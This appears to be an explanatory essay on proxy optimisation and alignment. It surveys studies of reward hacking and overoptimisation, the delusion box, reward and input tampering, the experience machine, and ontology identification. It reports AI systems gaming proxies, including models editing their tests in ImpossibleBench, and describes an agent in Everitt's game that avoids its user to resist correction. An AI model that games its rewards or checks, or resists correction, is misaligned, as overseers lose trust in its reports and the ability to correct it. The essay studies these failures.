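| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | Holds | Fails |

From either starting point, people end up about 2.4 below the best state. Neth suggests comparing this loss with the loss from the effort of working out what they really value. If the second loss is smaller, they should make that effort and drop the proxy.

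Actual Balance gives the right answer in both rows, but it is nearly circular, since part of the condition is that minimising the omitted feature makes things worse. It is more useful as a question for designers, who can ask whether they would give up all of some omitted thing to get more of everything the proxy includes. None of these results shows how soon the harm will come.

The result about minimums also covers look-alikes, because the proof holds even if people don't value what the proxy counts. The 10 units for a genuine smile can be split into 1 for the shape and 9 for the amusement behind it. A proxy that counts shapes omits the amusement, so the agent cuts amusement to zero to free resources for more shapes.

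### When a correlation breaks down

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a familiar way of behaving, which they call the base policy. A score is a proxy if it correlates with true value in the situations the base policy leads to. The proxy is hackable if an agent that maximises it can end up with less true value than the base policy produces.

In one simulation, self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. When people drive normally, journeys are shorter when average speeds are higher. But cars trained to raise the average speed block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. In another simulation, a robot that is supposed to water tomatoes can instead stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

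Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true value an agent gains by changing its behaviour:

gain in value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are in standard deviations, and r is the correlation under familiar behaviour. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how unusual the new situations are. It equals the average, over the new behaviour, of how many times more common each situation has become, minus 1.

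Suppose that people's faces show a genuine smile 10 per cent of the time, a spasm 0.1 per cent of the time and neither for the rest. The correlation between smile-shapes and genuine smiles is then 0.994. An agent could double the genuine smiling by telling jokes, or put every face into a permanent spasm:

| | More jokes | Permanent spasms |
|---|---|---|
| Time with a genuine smile | 20% | 0% |
| Time with a spasm | 0.1% | 100% |
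| χ² | 0.11 | 999 |
| Lowest change in genuine smiling that the formula allows | +9.0 points | −10.0 points |
| Actual change | +10 points | −10 points |

Even a correlation of 0.994 offers no protection once spasms become a thousand times more common. The formula doesn't apply to situations that never arise under familiar behaviour, such as molecular smiley faces.

### Measuring the rise and fall

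Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising a language model harder against a learned proxy. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They then trained smaller reward models as proxies, using data labelled by the gold model.

One way to pursue a proxy is to generate n answers and keep the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score of the chosen answers follows

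gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers differ from the model's usual ones. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the gold score peaks when the proxy picks the best of about 150 answers. It is back where it started at the best of about 24 million. They proposed the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the last d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

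Random error in the proxy wouldn't by itself make the curve turn down. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy will then score, on average, 1 point above average on gold. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores therefore still raises the gold score, but only by half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, but stop being better beyond some length.

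Other curves are possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy still picks the right answer if it overrates every answer by the same amount. Value may also fall almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model that raised its score by not committing to an answer. Its accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, though the test had only 84 questions.

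More recent experiments have found the same rise and fall with written marking criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model to answer medical questions, with a weaker language model checking its answers against lists of criteria. A stronger model marked some of the answers as a check. The stronger model's scores peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker model's scores climbed to 72 per cent. A model can meet a criterion such as "well-organized" on every question by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains.

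A more accurate judge isn't necessarily a better target. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained language models to judge stories, again with a larger model as the gold standard. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the larger model more often than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, writing models trained by the quicker judges reached higher ratings from the larger model. The rating of a model trained by one reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a model trained by an off-the-shelf version of the same judge was rated 542. The quick and reasoning judges had also been trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the lower ratings.

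All these curves depend on the gold judge, which is itself a model. If a look-alike fools both judges, both scores rise and the curve doesn't show the problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

### Stopping early

If a proxy works at first and fails later, one remedy is to pursue it less hard. In one version, which Neth calls "chill optimization", people let a system raise a proxy, stop it when things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. Developers often penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments this penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

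Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far to go when the proxy comes from M comparisons between answers. If K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Developers should therefore let K grow only in line with log M, because beyond that they risk exploiting the proxy's errors. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. The rule fitted the experiments well, although plain log M did about equally well with the smallest proxy.

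Stopping when things get worse requires someone to notice. Neth admits that this is difficult, because harm may be delayed or have some other cause, and the system must also let people switch it off. Look-alikes make harm even harder to notice, because a person who sees only smile-shapes will think things are steadily improving.

Limiting effort may not help either. With 10 units of effort rather than 100, the agent that counts shapes makes 10 spasms instead of one genuine smile. That is less harmful than 100 spasms, but the proxy fails even at the earliest stage, because a spasm takes less effort than a genuine smile.

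### Staying near familiar behaviour

A limit on unfamiliar behaviour does discourage spasms, because they are rare in ordinary life. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on a proxy minus a penalty based on χ². In the table, higher numbers mean more true value, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Task | Familiar behaviour | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True value as the target |
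|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Controlling a pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Controlling blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty has to apply to the situations an agent brings about, not only to its actions. An agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time acts almost normally, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. When the researchers penalised only unusual actions, the agent did no better than familiar behaviour on this task.

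These results use the penalty strength that produced the most true value, which designers outside a simulation usually can't measure. The penalty also discourages good new options as well as bad ones. In the pandemic task, the agent achieved only about 11 per cent of the improvement that training on true value produced.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that doesn't change any attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain such a robot makes on it is a real gain. But nobody knows how to make a robot preserve things its designers never listed.

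They also suggest replacing the proxy regularly, so that the robot keeps trading what currently matters least for what matters most. If the robot changes nothing else, it reaches the best state in their model. Neth replies that people would have to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

Rougher ways of changing the proxy have helped somewhat. Yang and colleagues left out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always worked. On science questions, leaving out about half of the criteria reduced the fall from the peak to 16.4 points, compared with 21.5. Retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback also slows the decline but helps less each time, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

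### Uncertainty about the target

An agent can also treat its stated target as evidence of what people want, as in inverse reward design. But uncertainty about what they want may not stop it from making look-alikes when those take much less effort. Suppose the agent thinks it 20 per cent likely that people want any smile-shape and 80 per cent likely that they want only genuine smiles. With 100 units of effort, it can make either 100 spasms or ten genuine smiles. The spasms have an expected value of 0.2 × 100 = 20, while the genuine smiles are worth 10 on either interpretation. The agent therefore makes spasms, even though it thinks people probably don't want them. It would choose genuine smiles only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that people wanted only those.

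An agent that plans for the worst case makes the genuine smiles, because the spasms might be worth nothing. Asking first is even better if someone can answer correctly, as with testing the current in the earlier example.

Both approaches work only if the agent considers the possibility that people want genuine smiles. Developers sometimes train several reward models so that one can correct for another's mistakes, but Neth warns that all the models can miss the same feature. If each measures some version of smile-shape, a facial spasm that looks enough like a smile will score well on all of them, and the agent will have no reason to ask what people want.

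## Agents and people offered an illusion

An agent that causes facial spasms to raise a count of smile-shapes still has to change people's faces. If it scores itself by what its camera shows, it could leave the faces alone and change the picture instead. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would take this shortcut.

A "delusion box" is an imagined device that sits between the world and an agent and can rewrite observations before the agent receives them. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The initial program passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program, including one that always shows a perfect score.

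### An agent that prefers the box

Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, as part of what it observes, and tries to collect as much as possible. Honest action earns it 0.6 on average. It isn't sure that the box exists, and gives this a probability of p. If the box does exist, the agent can make it show a reward of 1 every time, so trying the box is worth at least p, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Honest action earns 0.6 if the box exists and at the very most 1 if it doesn't. The agent is therefore sure to prefer the box once

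p > 0.6p + (1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At p = 0.75, for instance, the box is worth at least 0.75 and honest action at most 0.70. In general the threshold is 1/(2 − r), where r is the average honest reward.

These bounds assume the case most favourable to honesty, so the agent may well switch earlier. If honest action earns 0.6 whether or not the box exists, the agent will switch once p passes 0.6. Raising the honest reward to 0.9 raises the formula's threshold to about 0.91, but this only delays the switch, because an agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists.

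The agent uses the box because that is the easiest way to reach its proxy target, not because it misperceives anything. It wrote the program that produces the reward, and it may know that nothing else has changed.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. One has a goal that it can reach only once, judges success by its observations alone, and values success half as much with each step of delay. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal without the box, but the box can display success in three, it will use the box once p exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or about 0.8 per cent. The other gets its utility from predicting its observations correctly, so it makes the box show something predictable.

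Only the fourth kind of agent, which seeks knowledge, has a reason to leave the box alone. It gains most from observations it didn't expect, and a program it wrote itself can't keep surprising it. But it has no interest in smiles or strawberries, so designers who want those things need a different agent.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent absorbed in an illusion need not be harmless, using a case in which the world can alter the agent's code. The box changes only the reward, so the agent still sees its surroundings. The only threat to its reward is that something replaces its program with a simpler one, which sets the box to show 0. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent that aims only to keep its code intact. This is a special case, and they offer most of their results as arguments rather than full proofs.

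### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard, who had once proposed teaching machines to value human happiness through faces and voices, soon suggested a remedy. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) illustrates it with his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He is assessing the dogs in his picture of the world, not anything he currently sees or hears. He would therefore avoid delusions that gave him a false picture of them. He can still enjoy a film because he knows it is make-believe.

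He proposes that an agent compute its utility in two steps. First it infers a model of the world from its history h, the record of everything it has done and observed. It picks the model q with the highest value of P(h | q) × ρ(q), where P(h | q) is how probable the model makes that history and ρ(q) is higher for shorter models. Then it considers which hidden states of the world could lie behind the history, and averages their utilities:

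u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over the possible sequences of hidden states z.

Under Hibbard's formula, the household robot that could prop up photographs instead of chairs must estimate the probability that a real chair produced the camera image. If it remembers propping up a photograph in that spot, the probability is close to 0, and so is the utility. The history therefore has to include the agent's actions, because the image alone may not show who arranged it.

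One of Hibbard's two examples concerns a hidden quantity that is either true or false, like a lamp in another room that is either on or off. Every fourth step, the lamp is randomly set to on or off, and it stays that way until the next draw. A display normally shows the agent whether the lamp is on, but the agent can take over the display and make it show anything. Before each step, the agent makes a guess, which earns 1 if it matches the lamp and 0 otherwise.

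An agent that leaves the display alone can predict the lamp on three steps out of four and is right half the time on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it takes over the display permanently, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. If the designers had scored the guesses against the display instead of the lamp, the agent's best plan would have been to make the display repeat each guess, which would have given it a perfect score.

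The agent has to discover that the lamp exists before it can value the lamp. During a training period, it can take over the display for a step or two and then release it. The display usually goes back to what it showed before, so something other than the display must have stored the old value.

Hibbard thinks such agents avoid delusion because they need accurate estimates of the state of the world. This is true of the lamp, where the agent earns utility by being right, but not of many other goals. Suppose an agent wants John Smith to be healthy, thinks it 70 per cent likely that he is, and can do nothing about it. Checking would make it more certain one way or the other, but the average of its possible later estimates would still be 70 per cent. If it blinds itself with the box, its estimate stays at 70 per cent, so it neither gains nor loses from the illusion. It has a reason to keep looking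 only if it can use what it learns, for instance by calling a doctor.

Hibbard acknowledges that he offers examples instead of a proof covering a broad class of agents. The designers also have to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model, so they can only supply something like a name, a description or some pictures and hope that it later matches something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) adds that the model has to be accurate, though he notes that a bad model causes simpler disasters than delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

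An agent might also try to replace its goal with one that an illusion could satisfy. Hibbard proves that his agent won't do this if it changes itself only for a strict gain and nothing else can read or rewrite its program. The agent judges every change by its present goal, and a later self with a different goal would serve that present goal no better. Hibbard thinks similar reasoning keeps him from becoming addicted to methamphetamine, because he values his health and his wife now and can foresee that addiction would make him stop valuing them.

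The proof also applies to utility functions that aren't based on a model, and it works just as well for a mistaken goal, such as one that counts spasms as smiles.

### Tampering with the score or the camera

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates two ways an agent could corrupt its reward. It could alter the function that computes the reward, or feed that function false information, as with the delusion box. A self-driving car would be doing the second if it stopped driving because it had found a bug in its GPS receiver that made it appear to have arrived.

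Everitt and colleagues define the second kind of tampering by what the camera's image normally reveals about the task, such as whether there is a chair. A robot that holds up a photograph of a chair changes this relation between the image and the task, even though the camera still works normally and shows whatever is in front of it. A definition based on whether the camera works would miss this case.

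They analyse both kinds with diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if a path of arrows leads from its actions through that thing to its reward. If designers remove the path, they remove the reason, however capable the agent becomes. A path that remains shows only that the agent may have such a reason.

Their running example is a game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on switches that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. What it does depends on how it plans:

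| How the agent plans | What the best agent of this kind does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Switches on the reward for both objects and collects both |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and plans as if it would always follow that function | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and ends up collecting diamonds |
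| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what people want | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The second agent has no use for the switches, but it resists correction for the same reason. The third accepts correction only because it ignores how correction will change its later behaviour. The fourth resembles Yudkowsky's agent that treats its goal as a guess about something outside itself. Its designers have to give it an accurate account of how people's corrections relate to what they want.

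In another version of the game, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. A standard agent covers its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's idea and base the reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are instead of on the camera image. Because the agent can also clear the lens, keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict future images.

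A reward based on the agent's beliefs works only if the reward function interprets them correctly, even if the agent changes how it stores them. The same pair of numbers could mean "probably a diamond" in one model and "probably not" in the next. Future observations also have to reveal the difference between real things and look-alikes at least sometimes, because a model trained only to predict observations doesn't predict any better by representing a difference that never shows up in them. If nobody ever cuts open the plastic strawberries, the agent's beliefs may not distinguish them from real ones, and then the reward won't either.

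Everitt and colleagues describe what ideal planners would do and leave tests of their remedies to later work. The problem does appear in trained systems. The tomato-watering robot in the sprinkler is a case of false input. The language models in ImpossibleBench edited their tests, which is similar to altering a reward function, though those tests scored the models without training them. Neither experiment tried a reward based on the agent's beliefs.

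### Nozick's experience machine

Everitt and colleagues count virtual reality as a real case of input tampering, because people use it partly to feel that they are somewhere more interesting. Philosophers have argued for decades about how far people would go in accepting an illusion, and whether they would be right to do so.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers his 1989 version, in which you would enter for life and forget having done so. Other people could have machines too, so nobody would need you to stay out to help them. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

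His argument counts against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. If hedonism were true, life in the machine would be better. People's refusals to enter it don't strictly prove hedonism false, because most people could value something that isn't really good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which many people care about reality for its own sake because it really is valuable. Even without that inference, if people refuse for the sake of reality, they value something besides their own experience.

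Hedonists reply that people may refuse for other reasons. They may refuse simply because the thought of entering the machine is unpleasant. They may also ignore the terms of the offer, for example by worrying that the machine might malfunction. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, found signs of this in 34 per cent of those who refused. Some people mention responsibilities to others, which may be a good reason to stay but doesn't show that staying is better for the person who stays.

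The most discussed reply is that people have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Everyone who considers Nozick's offer believes they already live in reality, so choosing reality also means choosing no change.

### Turning the offer round

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, de Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, tells you that your entire life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to leave it. Some students read that their real selves were in a maximum security prison, others read that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third group learned nothing about their real lives.

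In this version the machine is the status quo, so the bias favours staying in it. Weijers tried to balance the two options with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. Boris has to choose one for the rest of his life, and participants say which would be best for him.

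Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's two lives differ in pleasure as well as in reality, and ran a version in which both would be equally happy. Weijers (2018) reported two further surveys in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of workshop slides. The first used a tidied-up form of Nozick's offer. In the second, all your family and friends have already entered their own machines and you can no longer reach them, but your machine would give you enhanced versions of them.

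| Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 offer, tested by Weijers | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, with equal pleasure | 81 | 10% |
| Tidied-up offer | 140 | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 68% |

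The Monaco result is the clearest sign of status quo bias. Students had a reason to leave if they valued reality or would enjoy being rich, yet half of them stayed. With only 24 students, though, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 31 to 69 per cent. Leaving would also have meant giving up everyone they knew, even if those people turned out to be part of a program. The prison result shows less, because someone can value reality a great deal and still not want to spend life in prison for it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may influence people's refusals.

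Weijers's figures suggest that status quo bias explains only part of people's refusals to enter the machine. According to his slides, removing irrelevant factors from the scenario raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a past divided equally between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last step deals with the status quo directly, although people may also be less attached to the status quo in someone else's life. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter. Weijers concludes that his version of the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

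Rowland's result is harder for hedonists to explain. With pleasure equal, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The questionnaire didn't list that answer as an option, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious flaw. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, raise another objection to comparisons of this kind. Boris can have reality without giving anything up, which they argue distorts people's judgement. Even someone 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters would have a reason to pick the real life, in case they were wrong. So the result suggests that people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

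The two stories about Boris don't contradict each other. Someone who values contact with reality as much as 3 units of pleasure will choose reality when the two lives are equally pleasant, and the machine when it offers more than 3 extra units. Rowland thinks many people similarly value reality, but value pleasure more.

The two later surveys suggest that people value reality partly for the other people in it. Someone who would enter the machine only after their friends had entered may want those friends themselves and not enhanced copies, as a woman may want the chair her grandfather built. Or they may value reality in general, but not enough to be lonely there. In either case, they would turn down a much more enjoyable life while their friends were still outside, which hedonism has trouble explaining.

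People also seem to mind artificial pleasure less when they can still perceive the real world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent when Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive.

### Building the preference in

A preference for reality is common among people but not universal, and an agent can be highly intelligent without it. The reward-seeking agent can understand the delusion box as well as Hibbard's agent does, but its utility function takes observations as input, while that of Hibbard's agent takes states of a world model. Explaining the box to the reward-seeking agent would only help it use the box.

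Nozick's machine, unlike Ring and Orseau's box, makes people forget that they entered it. Hibbard's agent keeps a full record of its actions, so its beliefs can stay accurate even when it tampers with the display. If it could erase that record, its behaviour would depend on exactly what its designers had told it to value. An agent that wanted to be confident later that some dogs were happy would have a reason to arrange the illusion and then wipe its memory, whereas one that wanted the dogs to be happy, and judged plans by its present model, would see that this plan wouldn't make them any happier.

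Designers also have to decide what an agent should do when people disagree about the machine. In Weijers's survey of 140 people, 58 per cent judged against using the machine and 42 per cent judged in favour, so an agent that put everyone in or kept everyone out would have gone against the judgement of many of them. The agent could ask each person, but only before they entered, because anyone inside would believe they were already living in reality.

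## A goal about diamonds when the model of the world changes

A goal that refers to things in a world model, as in Hibbard's design, may lose its meaning if the agent replaces the model. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the test case of designing an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Yudkowsky chose diamond because the amount of it seems to have an exact definition, the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

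Even this definition admits a look-alike: neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has a carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms at the centre of each molecule. An agent that maximises the count would still make diamonds, because nearly all the carbon atoms in a diamond qualify, compared with one in five in neopentane. The harder question is what the agent should count once it no longer thinks of atoms as the basic units of matter.

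### An agent that believes only in atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines designers who know chemistry but not nuclear physics. Their agent's world model is a list of atoms that records each atom's type (6 for carbon) and which atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. The agent considers only universes made of such atoms and prefers the simplest one that fits its observations.

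Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says nobody has a formula for it. The agent can't take the step anyway, because nuclei don't appear in any universe it considers. The simplest explanation left to it is that a gigantic computer, built from atoms without nuclei, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its webcam. So the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and its behavior is hard to predict.

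The agent would behave the same way if it believed in nuclei but gave every universe containing them the same utility. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that it lives in such a universe. One plan would make a million tonnes of what people call diamond. The other would have no effect in that universe, but would make one tonne in a universe where atoms have no nuclei. The first plan adds nothing to the agent's expected utility and the second adds 0.001 tonnes, so the agent chooses the second.

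Designers could avoid this particular failure by telling the agent about quantum physics, but physicists may yet discover a deeper theory. The problem could also arise without new physics. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds that lacks the entries its utility function counts. If the agent learned its model on its own, the designers might never have known where those entries were.

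### Carbon-14 and simulated diamonds

Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than the most common form and makes the same chemical bonds. The old definition didn't settle the question because the old model had no neutrons. The answer may depend on what people want the diamond for. Half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, which might matter if the diamond is part of a monument but would hardly matter if it is used in a drill.

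Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of someone we should care about a great deal. People might agree on every fact about chimpanzees' brains and abilities and still disagree about the answer. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities therefore makes a moral decision, perhaps without noticing. Redefining a category in this way can put its boundary in the wrong place even if nobody ever mislabelled an example.

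It is also unclear whether simulated diamonds should count. If the agent runs a detailed simulation of carbon atoms, its world model may represent the simulated atoms in the same format as real ones. A utility function based only on the format would count both, and the agent might fill its computers with simulated diamond because that takes fewer resources than making real diamond. Designers could exclude everything inside a computer. But if physicists then discovered that our own universe was a simulation, this rule would imply that there had never been any diamonds, and few people would accept that.

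Arbital suggests limiting the agent to kinds of model in which designers can trace causes and effects. The designers could then search each new model for something that fits a description of diamond, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The second method has the same problem as the strawberry labels, since a good fake also causes such pictures. The agent could ask its programmers about unclear cases, but it would also have to find them in its new model, and it may fail to if it defines them as things made of carbon atoms.

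A commenter there thinks the whole difficulty comes from trying to write the definition by hand, which everyone agrees won't work. An agent that learned from experience what a programmer is could use that ability to recognise programmers after a change in physics. This seems right for ordinary cases, but it helps less with carbon-14, because the agent's earlier experience may not show whether people would want to count it.

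### Matching the old states to the new ones

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, proposes a way to carry a goal from one model to another. An ontology is a model's account of what exists, and an ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal is no longer well defined in its new ontology. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms.

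His method applies to models with a limited number of hidden states. Each model gives the probability of moving between states after each action, and of each observation in each state. A computer program looks for a translation φ from new states to old ones, and for another translation in the opposite direction. With good translations, either model can stand in for the other. You could take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate the answer back. The program adjusts both translations until such predictions, and the predicted observations, match the direct ones as closely as possible. The value of a new state n is then

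U_new(n) = Σ φ(o | n) × U_old(o), summed over the old states o.

de Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation the program found in ten runs gives these values, and the last column applies the same translation to a different goal:

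| New place | Matching old place | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old place 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the middle place gets half value, which is a reasonable compromise in a corridor. Giving carbon-14 half value because it only partly matches the old "carbon" would be less reasonable, since people might want to count all of it or none.

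de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also handles look-alikes badly, because it matches states only by how they respond to the agent's actions and what the agent observes. Suppose the old model has a single state for a strawberry on the pedestal. The new model separates real strawberries from plastic ones, because people have told the agent that fakes exist, but none of its sensors or actions can tell them apart. Both new states match the old one equally well, so both get full value. If the agent had a knife, the plastic strawberry would behave differently and the match would be worse.

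### When the goal belongs to a person

An agent translating its own goal can examine both its old and new models of the world, but an AI that wants to help a person can't examine that person's model. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that this makes it hard even to say what it means to learn someone's values, because those values are about latent variables in the person's model.

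Suppose an AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A genocide is taking place in some of the worlds, but it appears only in an occasional picture of a news broadcast. People rank a world low if they notice such a picture, and otherwise they don't know about the genocide. The AI may conclude that people would prefer genocides to go unreported. It would then have learned what affects people's estimates of how good a world is, when what they care about is what actually happens in it.

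To work from the facts, the AI has to describe them in some model. If it uses the person's model, it will make the person's mistakes, and its plans may fail. If it uses its own, more accurate model, it may find nothing in that model that corresponds to what the person values. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't avoid this problem. Someone who lived before modern biology couldn't have judged a plan for genetic engineering, because their picture of the world didn't include genes.

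Some latent variables match nothing in the real world. In Wentworth's example, someone wants ghosts to be happy. An AI might be able to ignore this wish if there are no ghosts, but a follow-up essay by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, gives a harder case. In the essay, also called *The Pointers Problem*, most of a society's morality is about pleasing the ghosts of its ancestors, and people cite the ghosts as the reason to be honest and not to murder their relatives. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep these rules, drop them, or keep only those they would have adopted anyway. They may not trust their own first reaction, so an AI that only predicted that reaction wouldn't know what they would want after careful thought.

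Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might understand each of these problems in detail without having a variable for depression. It shouldn't aim to convince people that their depression is gone, or treat them less effectively by going back to their cruder model.

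Wentworth sees the task as finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that people have their own views about how an AI should interpret their concepts. He suggests a test that people can apply from within their own model by asking whether they believe the AI's estimates track the truth. The estimates needn't match their own. You might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed you are over your own. Likewise, most people would trust a laboratory over their own eyes to identify a diamond.

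The AI therefore also has to learn how people revise their concepts, and which revisions they would endorse on reflection. Wentworth replied that he still expects a general method for finding correspondences to work, as long as it can report when there is no match. He accepts that nobody has an obviously correct rule for that case. The two views are compatible. The method could find diamonds and report no match for ghosts, and the AI would then need Demski's approach to decide what to do about the ghosts.

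Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, would build the correspondence in from the start. In her proposal, a person has a core model that never changes but leaves much unspecified. Every hypothesis they might come to believe adds detail to this core and includes a map back to it. The core might specify only that the world contains some amount of diamond. One hypothesis could describe diamond in terms of atoms and another in terms of nuclei and electrons, but each would specify how much diamond there is in any state it describes. Because utility depends on the core, it remains defined whichever hypothesis turns out to be true.

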